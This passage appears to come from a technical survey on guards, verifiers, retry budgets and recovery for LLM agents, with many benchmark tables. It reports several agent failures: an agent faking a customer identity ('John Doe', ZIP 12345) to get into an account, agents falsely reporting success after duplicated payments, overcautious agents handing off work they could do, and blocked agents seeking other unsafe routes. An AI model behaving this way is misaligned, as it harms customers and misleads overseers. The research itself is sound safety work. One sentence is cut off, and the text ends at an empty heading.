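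An improvement that seems to come from feedback can have several causes. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides the gain from an improved coding harness used with a small Qwen model. Extra computing accounted for 23% of the gain, and a rule fitted to the benchmark that warned against large patches accounted for another 23%. The remaining 54% came from more general mechanisms, including a fixed message telling the agent that its last command had changed no files. Ordinary code can produce that message by comparing the files before and after the command.

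### Getting out of a repeated mistake

Agents sometimes repeat a step that has already succeeded. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), an agent booked a finished step again in roughly 20% of sampled replies. Showing it an accurate checklist cut the rate to 10%. Sending it a message that named the finished step, with an instruction not to repeat it, cut the rate to 1%.

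Asking the agent to confirm the step raised the rate to 35%. Many replies correctly said the step was complete, but then repeated the booking command as a kind of receipt. A judge that asked the refund agent "Did you send the $30?" might prompt it to send another $30, which the guard would allow if the total stayed within the limit. The message that worked best needed only a record of completed steps, which code can keep.

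An agent that keeps trying slightly different versions of the same bad plan is harder to notice. *ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2025) addresses this with two forms of model-written advice. After each action, a language model scores the agent's progress from 0 to 10. The system normally makes a small revision to the agent's instructions every three steps. If five scores in a row fall below 4, it asks a model to diagnose the whole approach and write a new plan, which the agent follows for five steps without further revisions. Fixed code chooses between the two forms of advice, but it relies on the model's scores.

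They tested this "dual-process routing" on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld, with 15 steps allowed for each task. The success rates were:

| Method | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No added feedback | 46.3% | 35.1% |
| Diagnosis of the whole approach only | 53.0% | 42.5% |
| Small revisions only | 69.4% | 61.2% |
| Both, with routing | 88.1% | 75.4% |

The feedback is almost entirely semantic, because no separate guard explains why an action was wrong. Extra computing may account for much of the improvement over no feedback. When Kadu and Krishnan gave three other methods a similar amount of computing on Qwen, those methods' success rates were only 2.7 to 6.7 points below the routed system's. The three methods also received a worked example, which the routed system did not. So the routing seems to help, but by much less than the 40-point gain over the unaided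 model. Giving the agent the same number of diagnoses at random moments would test whether their timing matters.

Varying an agent's attempts is a simpler way to break a pattern than giving it feedback. *TraceGraph* (2026) tested this by having a coding agent continue from a troubled point with more randomness in its output and no added advice. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, success rose by 3.4 points, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 8.7, so the effect could be zero.

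### Trying again, going back or asking a person

A judge also has to recognize when the current approach is worth continuing. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents a fault that lasted two tool calls. In 10 of 816 runs, the agent gave up and asked for help, and all ten produced an empty patch. In a group of 14 runs that continued despite the fault, all produced a patch and eight passed the hidden tests. A judge might have advised the agents to keep trying, but a fixed rule could also have retried the failed call a few times before involving a person. For the refund agent, that rule would need an exception for payments, because a call that seems to have failed may have sent the money.

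Going back a step is only useful if the software can do it reliably. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examines public reports about 50 agent harnesses and runtimes. Of 128 reports of recovery features in real use, only 19 describe a full recovery. Resuming from a saved checkpoint worked fully in 1 of 27 reports, and rolling back changes worked in 1 of 15. People are more likely to report failures than routine successes, so the true success rates are probably much higher. Some rollbacks also destroyed users' work, so a judge should be given information about what a rollback will erase before it recommends one.

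*EvoUndo* (2026) tests whether models can repair the instructions for undoing a change. Its agents modify their own harnesses and must provide undo instructions with each modification. The experimenters first damaged 120 sets of undo instructions that had known repairs. With up to four attempts, generic feedback led to 104 repairs, while regenerating the instructions led to only 4. But on 197 faulty sets that a model had produced by itself, no kind of feedback led to any repairs. Success on planted errors may therefore be weak evidence that feedback can fix the errors agents make in normal work.

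When a guard blocks an action, the agent can sometimes finish the task by another permitted route. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) adds guidance that helps agents find such routes, which substantially increased the share of tasks that some models finished without breaking the rules. The guidance comes from a trusted component, so the result doesn't show that an unreliable judge would do as well. If the guard rejected a refund because the original card had expired, the marketplace could supply a fixed list of approved alternatives, and a judge could help the agent choose among them.

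### A judge for repair but not for training

Some systems use the judge's verdict only when code can't reach one. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, which does this to find security flaws in programs. One model writes scripts that attack the program with hostile inputs, and FALCON runs them and records a trace of what the program does. Code first checks for crashes, then applies 21 detectors for signs of known weaknesses. If the result is still uncertain, a language model reads the trace and decides whether the program is insecure.

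FALCON uses this judge when a coding agent is repairing a program, because an unresolved verdict would waste a round of repair. It leaves the judge out when the verdict is used as a training reward. In that case, only a violation found by a code-based check lowers the security reward, and uncertain cases count as secure. Le and colleagues particularly want to avoid false rejects. A false reject during repair may cause one unnecessary revision, but repeated penalties for correct code during training could teach the model to write overcautious programs that work less well.

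On programs with known answers, the judge reduced errors overall:

| Method | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 2.62% | 2.33% |
| Code, with GPT-5 mini for uncertain traces | 0.17% | 2.73% |
| GPT-5.2 judging every trace | 0.18% | 23.92% |
| GPT-5.2 judging the source code | 28.05% | 50.43% |

The judge added only 0.4 percentage points of false rejects when it handled just the uncertain traces, so leaving it out of training is a cautious choice. None of the six reward settings in the training experiment included it, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the judge would have done.

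The repair experiment does compare sources of feedback. GPT-5.4 mini had five rounds with each source, and hidden tests checked whether its programs both worked and were secure. With FALCON, the share that passed rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. With a conventional code analyzer, it rose by 6.7 points. With a language model judging the source code, it did not rise, although the share of programs the judge approved had risen by 16 percentage points by the fifth round.

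Extra attempts don't explain FALCON's advantage, since the number of rounds was equal. Most of the gain probably comes from running the attacks and showing the agent what happened, because code classified about 97.5% of the labeled cases correctly without the judge. The comparison doesn't include FALCON without its trace judge, so it doesn't measure how much that judge contributed to the repairs.

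## What can be promised about finishing the task?

Even with FALCON's feedback, about 13% of the programs failed the hidden tests after five rounds. A judge can make success more likely, but some runs will use up their budget without finishing. How many depends on each attempt's chance of success and on whether one failure makes another more likely.

### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose each attempt to settle a claim succeeds with probability p, regardless of the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n:

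| Chance of success per attempt | All 5 attempts fail | All 10 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 35% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Good feedback can raise p, as the banking tests showed. A judge that raised it from 0.3 to 0.6 would cut failures after five attempts from 17% to 1%, which would still leave about 100 of 10,000 claims unsettled. Retries don't help when p is 0. For example, if the guard's records leave out the $20 that a customer paid for express delivery, the guard will reject the full refund every time, however well the judge explains the rejection.

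When p is above 0, (1 − p)^n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so an agent with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed with probability 1. This holds even if the attempts are not independent, as long as each has at least some fixed chance δ > 0 of success whatever happened before, because n attempts then all fail with probability at most (1 − δ)^n. Without that fixed minimum, eventual success may not be certain. If the chance started at 0.3 and halved after every failure, each attempt could still succeed, but the agent would fail forever about 51% of the time.

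Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, apply this assumption to a language model that writes software, which must pass four stages, ending with a formal check. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, the model needs 4/δ attempts on average to pass all four, which is ten when δ is 0.4. Their 90,000 trials match the formula closely, but these were simulations that drew random numbers from the same probability model, so they confirm the arithmetic and don't test whether language models behave this way.

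### Why failures come together

In practice, an attempt is more likely to fail if the one before it failed, partly because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose half of all claims are easy, with a 90% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. First attempts succeed on 50% of claims. But nine in ten of the failures are hard claims, so second attempts succeed only 18% of the time. After five attempts, about 30% of claims remain unsettled. Someone who knew only the 50% figure and assumed the attempts were independent would expect 3%.

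*RetryRoute* (2026) found a similar pattern in image editing, where retries succeeded only 17–53% as often as first attempts. Switching to another model often helped, but it does not always help. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which used coding tasks made up of 20 successive requests, all ten models failed all eight attempts at 19 of the tasks. When two models failed the same task, they first went wrong at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were unrelated.

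Giving the work to a second copy of the same model helps even less. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on one model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. The experiment tested agents, not judges, but a judge running on the agent's model may well overlook the same things the agent does.

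Earlier failures can also make later attempts worse, because the agent reads them before trying again. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that seeing a failed call made small models more likely to repeat it. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, examines a coding agent that solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang attributes the shortfall to the failed attempt contaminating the context, which cuts the chance of success on later attempts to 11.3%, and suggests clearing the context before each retry.

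The evidence for that explanation is weak. Yang chose the 11.3% figure to match this one result, and hard tasks alone could have produced the same shortfall. Another agent in the paper started each attempt afresh, so nothing from earlier ones could have misled it. It still solved only 49.5% of its tasks within five attempts, compared with the 86.7% expected if the attempts were independent. Clearing the context would also remove the guard's reason and the judge's advice. It may be better to keep those and remove only the failed call.

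*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough way to discount attempts that tend to fail together. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two attempts, k attempts are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten attempts are worth about 1.8, and no number of attempts is worth more than 2. A judge may therefore do the most good by getting the agent to try something different.

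### Replacing "eventually" with a limit

None of this guarantees R2, which requires the agent to settle every valid claim eventually. A marketplace could instead require the agent to do so within ten attempts. Like the 14-day deadline, this is a safety property that code can check but not enforce, because code can't make the tenth attempt succeed.

Code can enforce a weaker rule, that after ten failed attempts the agent stops and the claim goes to a person. The rule also needs a time limit, because an agent that hangs during its third attempt never reaches its tenth. With both limits, the marketplace can promise this whatever the agent and the judge do. The software can't guarantee that the person will ever settle the claim, which is a new liveness question.

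Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a single loop with a maximum of m attempts stops after at most m, as long as each call to the agent and the gate returns. This doesn't guarantee that the task gets finished. They tested their software with a scripted worker that repaired one faulty record per attempt and a limit of ten attempts. The worker repaired eight faulty records in eight attempts. When there were twelve, the run stopped after ten attempts and left two unrepaired.

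Their software can also stop early when an agent makes no progress. With this limit set to three attempts, a worker that never repaired anything stopped after three instead of ten. The limit reduces computation but would also cut off an agent whose fourth attempt would have worked.

### Steps that send work back to each other

In a task with several steps, a step may fail because of a mistake in an earlier one. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore allow the work to return to an earlier step after a failure. Each step that runs again gets its full number of attempts, since it might otherwise have none left.

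Refilling budgets in this way can produce an endless run. Suppose one step sets the amount of a refund and another drafts a letter explaining it. Each has three attempts, and a step that uses all three can send the claim to the other step and refill that step's budget. The letter step fails three times and sends the claim back to the amount step. The amount step then fails three times and returns the claim, giving the letter step three new attempts. The two steps can repeat this exchange forever without either exceeding its limit.

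Bhardwaj and colleagues prevent this with a single limit, R, on how many times work can go back during the whole run. Nothing refills it. Strictly speaking, a separate limit for each step would also work if nothing refilled those limits, because a finite number of credits must run out. A single limit is easier to check and gives a simple worst case. If step v has at most m_v attempts each time it runs, then

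total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (sum of all the m_v).

For example, a refund workflow might allow two attempts to find the order, three to set the amount and three to draft the letter, or at most eight attempts per pass. If work can go back twice, the run has at most three passes and 3 × 8 = 24 attempts. The operator can work this out before the run starts. If the judge comments once after each failed attempt, the operator also pays for at most 24 comments.

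The proof tracks two numbers, the returns still available and the attempts left in the current pass. They start at (2, 8). Each attempt lowers the second number. Sending work back lowers the first number but can raise the second to 8 again, for example from (2, 0) to (1, 8). If the pairs are ranked by the first number, with ties broken by the second, every move leads to a lower pair, and this can't continue forever. The budget provides a shrinking quantity like those in ordinary liveness proofs, but this proves only that the run ends.

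The true maximum is often lower. If the letter step always sends work back to the amount step, the agent never has to find the order again. The two extra passes then need at most six attempts each, which brings the maximum for the whole task to 20.

The theorem does not cover a run that is waiting for a person's approval, because a budget cannot guarantee that the person will answer. The count of returns also has to survive a crash. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep it in a permanent log, and a test they ran without that safeguard never finished.

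### When the first attempt may have worked

If a payment call times out, retrying it may pay the customer twice, because the first call may have gone through.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, put models in this position. A call has timed out, and a lookup shows no sign of its effect. The call may have failed before it ran, it may still be running, or it may have finished without the lookup having caught up. The safest way out is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request. The service acts at most once on each key, so the agent can repeat the request with the same key without causing a second effect. For a refund, the choices would lead to these numbers of payments:

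| Agent's choice | First call never ran | First call still running | First call finished, lookup out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues count a retry as justified only if the original key protects it or there is proof that the first call ended without effect and cannot take effect later. If the agent had neither of these grounds, the retry counts as unjustified even if it causes no duplicate.

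In one experiment, the prompt gave the valid key and explained how it worked, but also showed a second key that offered no protection. When the prompt called the second key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions, used the wrong key in 11, and left the problem unresolved in 19. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, made the right choice every time. The results suggest that a judge's choice of words could lead some agents to the wrong key. However, the experiment covered four artificial software tasks with the models' reasoning turned off, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake in normal use.

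An agent without a key can check whether the first call worked before it retries, but Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proved that this can't always prevent duplicates. Suppose an agent is guaranteed to complete the task within ten minutes, even if its first request never runs. In that case, it must send the request again within the ten minutes. If the first request is only slow and takes effect after an hour, the agent observes the same things during those ten minutes, so it still sends the request again, and both requests take effect. As in the consensus problem, the agent can't distinguish a lost message from a slow one.

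Li also tested nine recent models on simulated services, including billing and email. When a payment or other change had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. Across all nine models, the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so its report was a poor guide to whether anything had gone wrong.

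Waiting before checking works if there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive. When requests arrived 90 seconds late, a two-minute wait led to exactly one effect in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait led to exactly one effect in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes. When ordinary code attached keys automatically, 94% of runs had exactly one effect, and the average run took a minute and a half. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key.

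The guard for R1 won't catch a duplicate refund that keeps the total within the limit. The marketplace could have the guard create one key for each refund it approves and reuse that key on every retry, so neither the agent nor the judge has to choose a key.

Faults like these can also make the success rate from trouble-free tests a misleading estimate of p. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions, but only 39.0% when the experimenters introduced faults that the agents had to recover from.

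### When later work depends on the mistake

Going back to a saved checkpoint can cause a different problem. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that checks three people's calendars, proposes meeting times, and sends invitations for one of those times. The calendar data then turns out to have been out of date. The software can restore the state from before the calendar check and run that step again, but the invitations have already gone out, and the new list of proposed times may not include the one in the invitations.

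DART, their recovery system, therefore restores a checkpoint only under certain conditions:

- It can identify exactly which step failed.
- The checkpoint belongs to that step, and restoring it won't reopen unrelated work.
- No completed later step has used the failed step's output.
- The rules for the task allow the system to go back past any outside effects, such as a sent message.

If no checkpoint qualifies, DART blocks the restore and runs the whole task again. In one scheduling test, later work had already gone through when a step failed. Restoring from LangGraph's checkpoints never succeeded, while DART recovered every time by repeating one action. Running the whole task again also worked, but repeated about 25. In 47 recovery decisions, DART allowed 35 restores and blocked 12. An audit found no unsafe restores and no unnecessary blocks, though with only 35 restores, the true rate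 of unsafe ones could still be several percent.

DART relies on people to specify in advance what each step passes on and which effects cannot be undone. It acts only on failures that the software can detect, such as an error or a timeout, so something else would first have to detect that the calendar data was old. Rerunning the whole task, which Yang and colleagues treat as the safe fallback, could pay a customer twice unless the payment system recognized the repeated request.

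### Estimating the odds during a run

A fixed limit of ten attempts stops a promising run at the same point as a hopeless one. In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) proposes estimating the chance of success while the agent works. Developers first list the states an agent can be in and the actions it can take. The software records each move between states and uses the frequencies to build a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates quantities such as the chance of success or the expected number of steps.

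Suppose that in the records, the refund agent's next proposal after a rejection passes 30% of the time and fails 60% of the time, and the agent hands the claim to a person the other 10% of the time. The chance of settling the claim within two more attempts is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 48%. With no limit on attempts, it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%.

Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs and sometimes gets stuck in loops. AgentGuard calculates the highest probability of a fix and the lowest expected number of cycles, and can raise an alarm or end the run if either crosses a set threshold. Both figures assume that the agent makes the best available choices, so it may do worse. A low probability is therefore a fairly good reason to stop if AgentGuard's model of the agent is accurate, but a high one is weak evidence that the agent will succeed.

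AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani doesn't report how accurate its estimates are. Its model also treats every visit to a state alike. Unless the developers include the number of failures in the state, a tenth rejection is modeled the same way as the first, which brings back the assumption that past failures don't matter.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a related method that tests this assumption by checking whether knowing an agent's previous state, as well as its current one, improves predictions of what happens next. If it does, a model that uses only the current state is unsuitable. On seven sets of traces from controlled simulations, the predicted chance of success within a given number of steps was within 5.3 percentage points of the observed rate. The method has not yet been tested on raw traces from benchmarks such as τ-bench. For now, such estimates are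 better suited to ending a hopeless run early than to replacing a fixed limit.

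## What do guards do to safety and task success in experiments?

A guard takes options away from an agent. In some experiments, agents with a guard finished fewer tasks, but in others a guard raised task success by 10 percentage points or more. The results differ partly because experimenters defined success differently.

### Safe actions and safe tasks

Suppose the marketplace adds a rule that the refund agent must check a customer's identity before paying. Out of 100 valid claims, an unguarded agent settles 60 but skips the check in 10 of them. A guard would block those 10 refunds, so every refund that goes through follows the rule. The agent still settles 60 claims if it then checks the 10 customers' identities and pays them, but only 50 if it gives up on them.

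In their survey, Dantas and colleagues measure the outcome with the safe success rate:

safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly with no rule broken) / (all tasks).

The unguarded agent has a success rate of 60% and a safe success rate of 50%. With the guard, the two rates are equal and lie between 50% and 60%. A perfect guard can therefore lower the ordinary success rate without losing any safe successes. The survey ranks this gap, between making single actions safe and completing whole tasks safely, among the field's most important open problems.

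Other violations also make the task fail. An agent that pays ten people whose claims are invalid, for example, has handled those claims wrongly. Blocking the payments can raise even the ordinary success rate, as long as the agent then rejects the claims.

Experimenters have to run the agent with the guard in place to find out which effect will be larger. Ray points out that blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, so tests on unguarded runs may not predict how a guarded agent will behave.

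### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. In the simplest version, the model called tools directly. In the second, it played three roles: a planner chose the next step, an actor proposed a tool call, and a verifier approved or rejected it. The third also gave the verifier the company's safety rules. After a rejection, the actor read the verifier's reason and tried again. If the verifier rejected three proposals in one turn, the system ran the last one anyway.

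The verifier is a prompted language model, so this experiment tests a veto judge whose veto eventually lapses. It doesn't test a deterministic guard.

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of proposals that broke the rules, yet the rate of safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. Dantas and colleagues cite this as their main evidence that blocking unsafe actions doesn't produce safely completed tasks, but warn that it rests on a single study.

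The verifier did not cause the low rate of safe success, which was between 0% and 2.6% without it and between 0% and 4.7% when it had the safety rules. Ordinary success also changed little. GPT-OSS-20B went from 22.7% to 23.3% on airline tasks and from 21.2% to 21.5% on retail tasks. GLM-4-9B dropped from 28.7% to 25.3% on airline tasks, but that could easily be chance with 50 tasks and three runs.

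Most successful runs by GPT-OSS-20B broke a rule, usually because the agent made up an identifier. In one retail run that the benchmark counted as a success, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, which the search tool accepted, and got into an account.

That run had no verifier, but one might not have stopped it, because the verifier's prompt required it to approve every search for a customer's identity. Blocked agents sometimes look for another unsafe route. But only 28 runs in the study reached the limit of three rejections, so the verifier must have approved the violation in most of the unsafe successes.

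The paper also concludes that agents rarely recover after a block, but they rarely succeeded even without one. Runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with only a rejection. Success fell much further, to 7.7%, in runs with both.

The verifier slowed the agents down at first. Within five turns, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0% of airline tasks without a verifier and 9.3% with one, but by turn 15 the gap had almost closed. GLM-4-9B kept improving up to its limit of 30 turns. At 15 turns, its success rate was 20.7% with the verifier and safety rules, but the paper gives its rate without the verifier as 17.3% in one table and 22.0% in another, so it is unclear whether the verifier helped or hurt at that point.

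Allowing more turns helped only a little on harder tasks. In a separate test on retail tasks, raising GPT-OSS-20B's limit from 15 to 30 turns increased success from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it further, up to 80, brought no more improvement.

The clearest drawback was the extra computation. The versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), though the planner accounts for part of that increase.

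### When blocking rescues the task

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, includes airline tasks in which the right response is to refuse. A customer may ask to cancel a reservation that isn't eligible for cancellation. The airline's policy forbids it, but the cancellation tool will cancel any reservation that exists. The task then fails because the final database is wrong, although the agent never receives an error message.

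*Reason Less, Verify More* found that 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures on the airline tasks were silent in this way. The experimenters added four guards. One blocked cancellations that the policy doesn't allow, and the others covered baggage charges, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hadn't read. When a guard rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could try something else.

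With the guards, the success rate on the 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. When the experimenters repeated the test with new random seeds and three times as many runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent. The share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

The improvement came mostly from the 26 tasks on which a guard rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose by 5 percentage points, which could be chance. In one task, the customer lies about the circumstances of a booking to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the guard handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without it did so in at most one of 16, because the guard checked the database rather than relying on the customer's story.

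The four guards varied in quality. The experimenters compared each rejection with the correct solution to the task. All 161 of the cancellation guard's rejections were right, but 40 of the baggage guard's 42 were wrong. In a test with five candidate guards, removing the cancellation guard lowered success, while removing any other guard raised it.

GPT-5.2, a stronger model, also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from 0.4 to 20.8 points and nobody has repeated the test. Some tasks got worse with the guards. On one, GPT-4o-mini kept getting rejected and failed all five attempts.

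These results have two limits. The experimenters wrote the guards for the same tasks they tested them on, so guards for unfamiliar tasks might do less well. The software also lets a call through if a guard crashes, which avoids some false rejects but means the safety guarantee doesn't hold in those cases.

### Checking a whole plan before acting

A guard that checks one call at a time may leave the agent without a next step. Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, is meant to avoid this by checking a complete plan before the agent calls any tools.

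Guards need formal rules, which a language model drafts from the policy documents and tool descriptions and a person then checks and corrects. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 rules for τ²-bench's airline tasks, 33 for its retail tasks, and 41 for Toolathlon, which tests long jobs such as editing documents and managing files.

For each request, Soteria then works in stages:

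1. A language model writes a plan as a kind of flowchart, with a tool call at each step and conditions that decide which branch to take. It can reuse verified sub-plans for common procedures, such as a cancellation.
2. Dafny, a program that checks proofs about code, examines the plan. It checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that no branch gets stuck, and that every path follows the rules.
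3. If a check fails, the planner receives a description of the problem and tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes completely, Soteria uses the one that came closest.
4. The agent follows the plan, with a guard checking each call against the same rules. After a block, the agent sees the reason and the steps that remain in the plan.

Suppose a plan looks up a reservation, confirms that the customer booked it less than 24 hours ago, and cancels it. The airline also requires a check that the customer hasn't already taken one of the flights. Dafny finds that the plan can reach the cancellation without that check, so the planner has to add the check before anything happens to the reservation.

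The same method can cover required follow-up actions, which a guard that checks single calls cannot enforce. For example, a Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria's plans contain no loops, so every path ends, and Dafny can confirm that a read follows each write on every path. The agent may still depart from the plan, so the software checks again for missing follow-ups when the task ends.

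In the main tests, Soteria had no rule violations with any of four models. These are the results for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6:

| Tasks | Completed, no guard | Completed safely, no guard | Completed safely, Soteria | Cost per task, no guard | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
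| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

The retail gain was largely in liveness. Violations had spoiled only 7 points' worth of completed tasks, so blocking them can't explain most of the gain. The unguarded agent was too cautious. It made the necessary change in only 57% of the retail tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it handed the customer to a person instead. In one case it looked up everything it needed for an exchange and then gave up. The plan helped by telling the agent which change to make and when.

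Toolathlon shows a cost in the other direction. Soteria completed more tasks safely than the unguarded agent did, but fewer tasks overall.

The customer-service tasks cost more with Soteria because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. For Gemini 3 Flash on airline tasks, the cost per task rose from 2 to 13 cents. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and with it Opus wasted so many fewer steps that the cost fell by more than half.

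He and colleagues also tested AgentSpec, an existing system that checks each call against written rules but has no fallback plan when it blocks one, so it offers little help to an agent that already does too little. Its effect depended on the model and the tasks. It raised safe success from 34% to 50% with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, but lowered it from 46.5% to 37.7% with Opus on retail tasks.

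For some agents, the plan adds less than the main results suggest. In five further runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, safe success averaged 50.8% with Soteria, 48.0% with AgentSpec and 35.2% with no guard. The 95% intervals for Soteria and AgentSpec overlapped, but AgentSpec allowed an average of 4.4 violations per run, while Soteria allowed none.

"No violations" also means only that the agent broke none of the written rules, which can be wrong or incomplete. He et al. corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

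### Model-based checks with mixed results

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as agents. Without checks, the agents changed the database when they should have refused in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. Im then added a verifier, a prompted GPT-4.1-mini, to check every change before it was made. In the strictest version, the agent could revise a rejected change twice. If the verifier still rejected it, the software blocked the change and ended the conversation.

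The strictest version of the verifier did not significantly reduce forbidden changes for either model in either domain. On retail tasks, there were almost no forbidden changes to prevent, and GPT-4.1 did somewhat worse with the verifier. It lost 17 correct outcomes and gained 4, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Two of the retail runs failed because the software, to save space, showed the verifier only the first 800 characters of each message in the conversation. In one run, the customer wanted to change a pending order, but the word "pending" came 950 characters into a tool's reply. The verifier rejected the change five times, mostly because it could find no evidence that the order was pending. In the other run, the cutoff removed the part where the customer had proved their identity. Im didn't measure how many failures the cutoff caused,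 but 59% of retail tool replies were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% of airline ones.

Im also shows that a team using a language model to score its agents might not notice a guard's effect. Human reviewers confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 conversations. GPT-4.1-mini, reading the transcripts, passed all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6. When it also had the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 correct conversations. A few lines of code caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred. Someone has to specify in advance which requests should lead to a change for this check to work.

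*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared advice with a veto. A language model predicted the outcomes of the agent's proposed actions. In one condition, the agent could ask for a prediction and was free to ignore it. In another, a predicted violation blocked the action, and the agent had to propose a new one.

On office-style computer tasks, the veto raised the safety score of all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points on a 100-point scale. Task completion changed by anywhere from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 8.4. Optional advice raised the safety score of two agents and lowered it for the other two. On simulated household tasks, the veto raised the share of tasks that Gemini-3.7-Flash completed safely from 20% to 33%, but lowered it for the other three agents. The veto used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without prediction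 on the office tasks, and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

The agents asked for the optional advice in only 25–47% of office tasks and at most 16% of household tasks. When they asked during office tasks, they usually changed their action, but safety improved at most a fifth of the time.

An agent may score high on safety only because it gets little done. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictions given to one agent, its safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. Reports of a guard's safety should therefore include the completion rate.

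### Letting a guard abstain

Some false rejects come from guards that give a verdict without enough information. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested whether letting a deterministic check abstain helps. The main test used 9,930 shell commands, the typed instructions that coding agents use to operate a computer. One in five was valid, and the rest had a mistake, such as naming a program that doesn't exist or using an option that the program doesn't accept.

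The full check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and falsely rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. All the false rejects came from checking options, because the software got its list of each program's options from help pages that were incomplete or hard to parse. When the check let through commands with the most ambiguous type of option, false rejects fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many invalid commands.

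That improvement is slightly overstated. None of the invalid commands in the test contained an option of the ambiguous type, so abstaining on that type could not have missed any of them. Some real mistakes would probably get through.

If errors were independent, a 7% false-reject rate would give an agent that ran 20 valid commands a 77% chance of at least one false reject. Althoubi suggests blocking only commands that are certainly wrong, because their syntax is broken or the program doesn't exist, and warning the agent about suspicious options. This would block half of the invalid test commands and none of the valid ones.

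A guard that can't verify a file edit has to refuse it. If an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 and someone has since added a line above them, the software will overwrite the wrong text without reporting an error. In the tests, a shift of one line led to a wrong edit in 99.1% of cases. Althoubi built a tool that applies an edit only if it can clearly match the surrounding text. It made one wrong edit in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a looser method.

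These tests measure single actions. They don't show whether an agent would complete more tasks with the checks in place.

### Why the results differ

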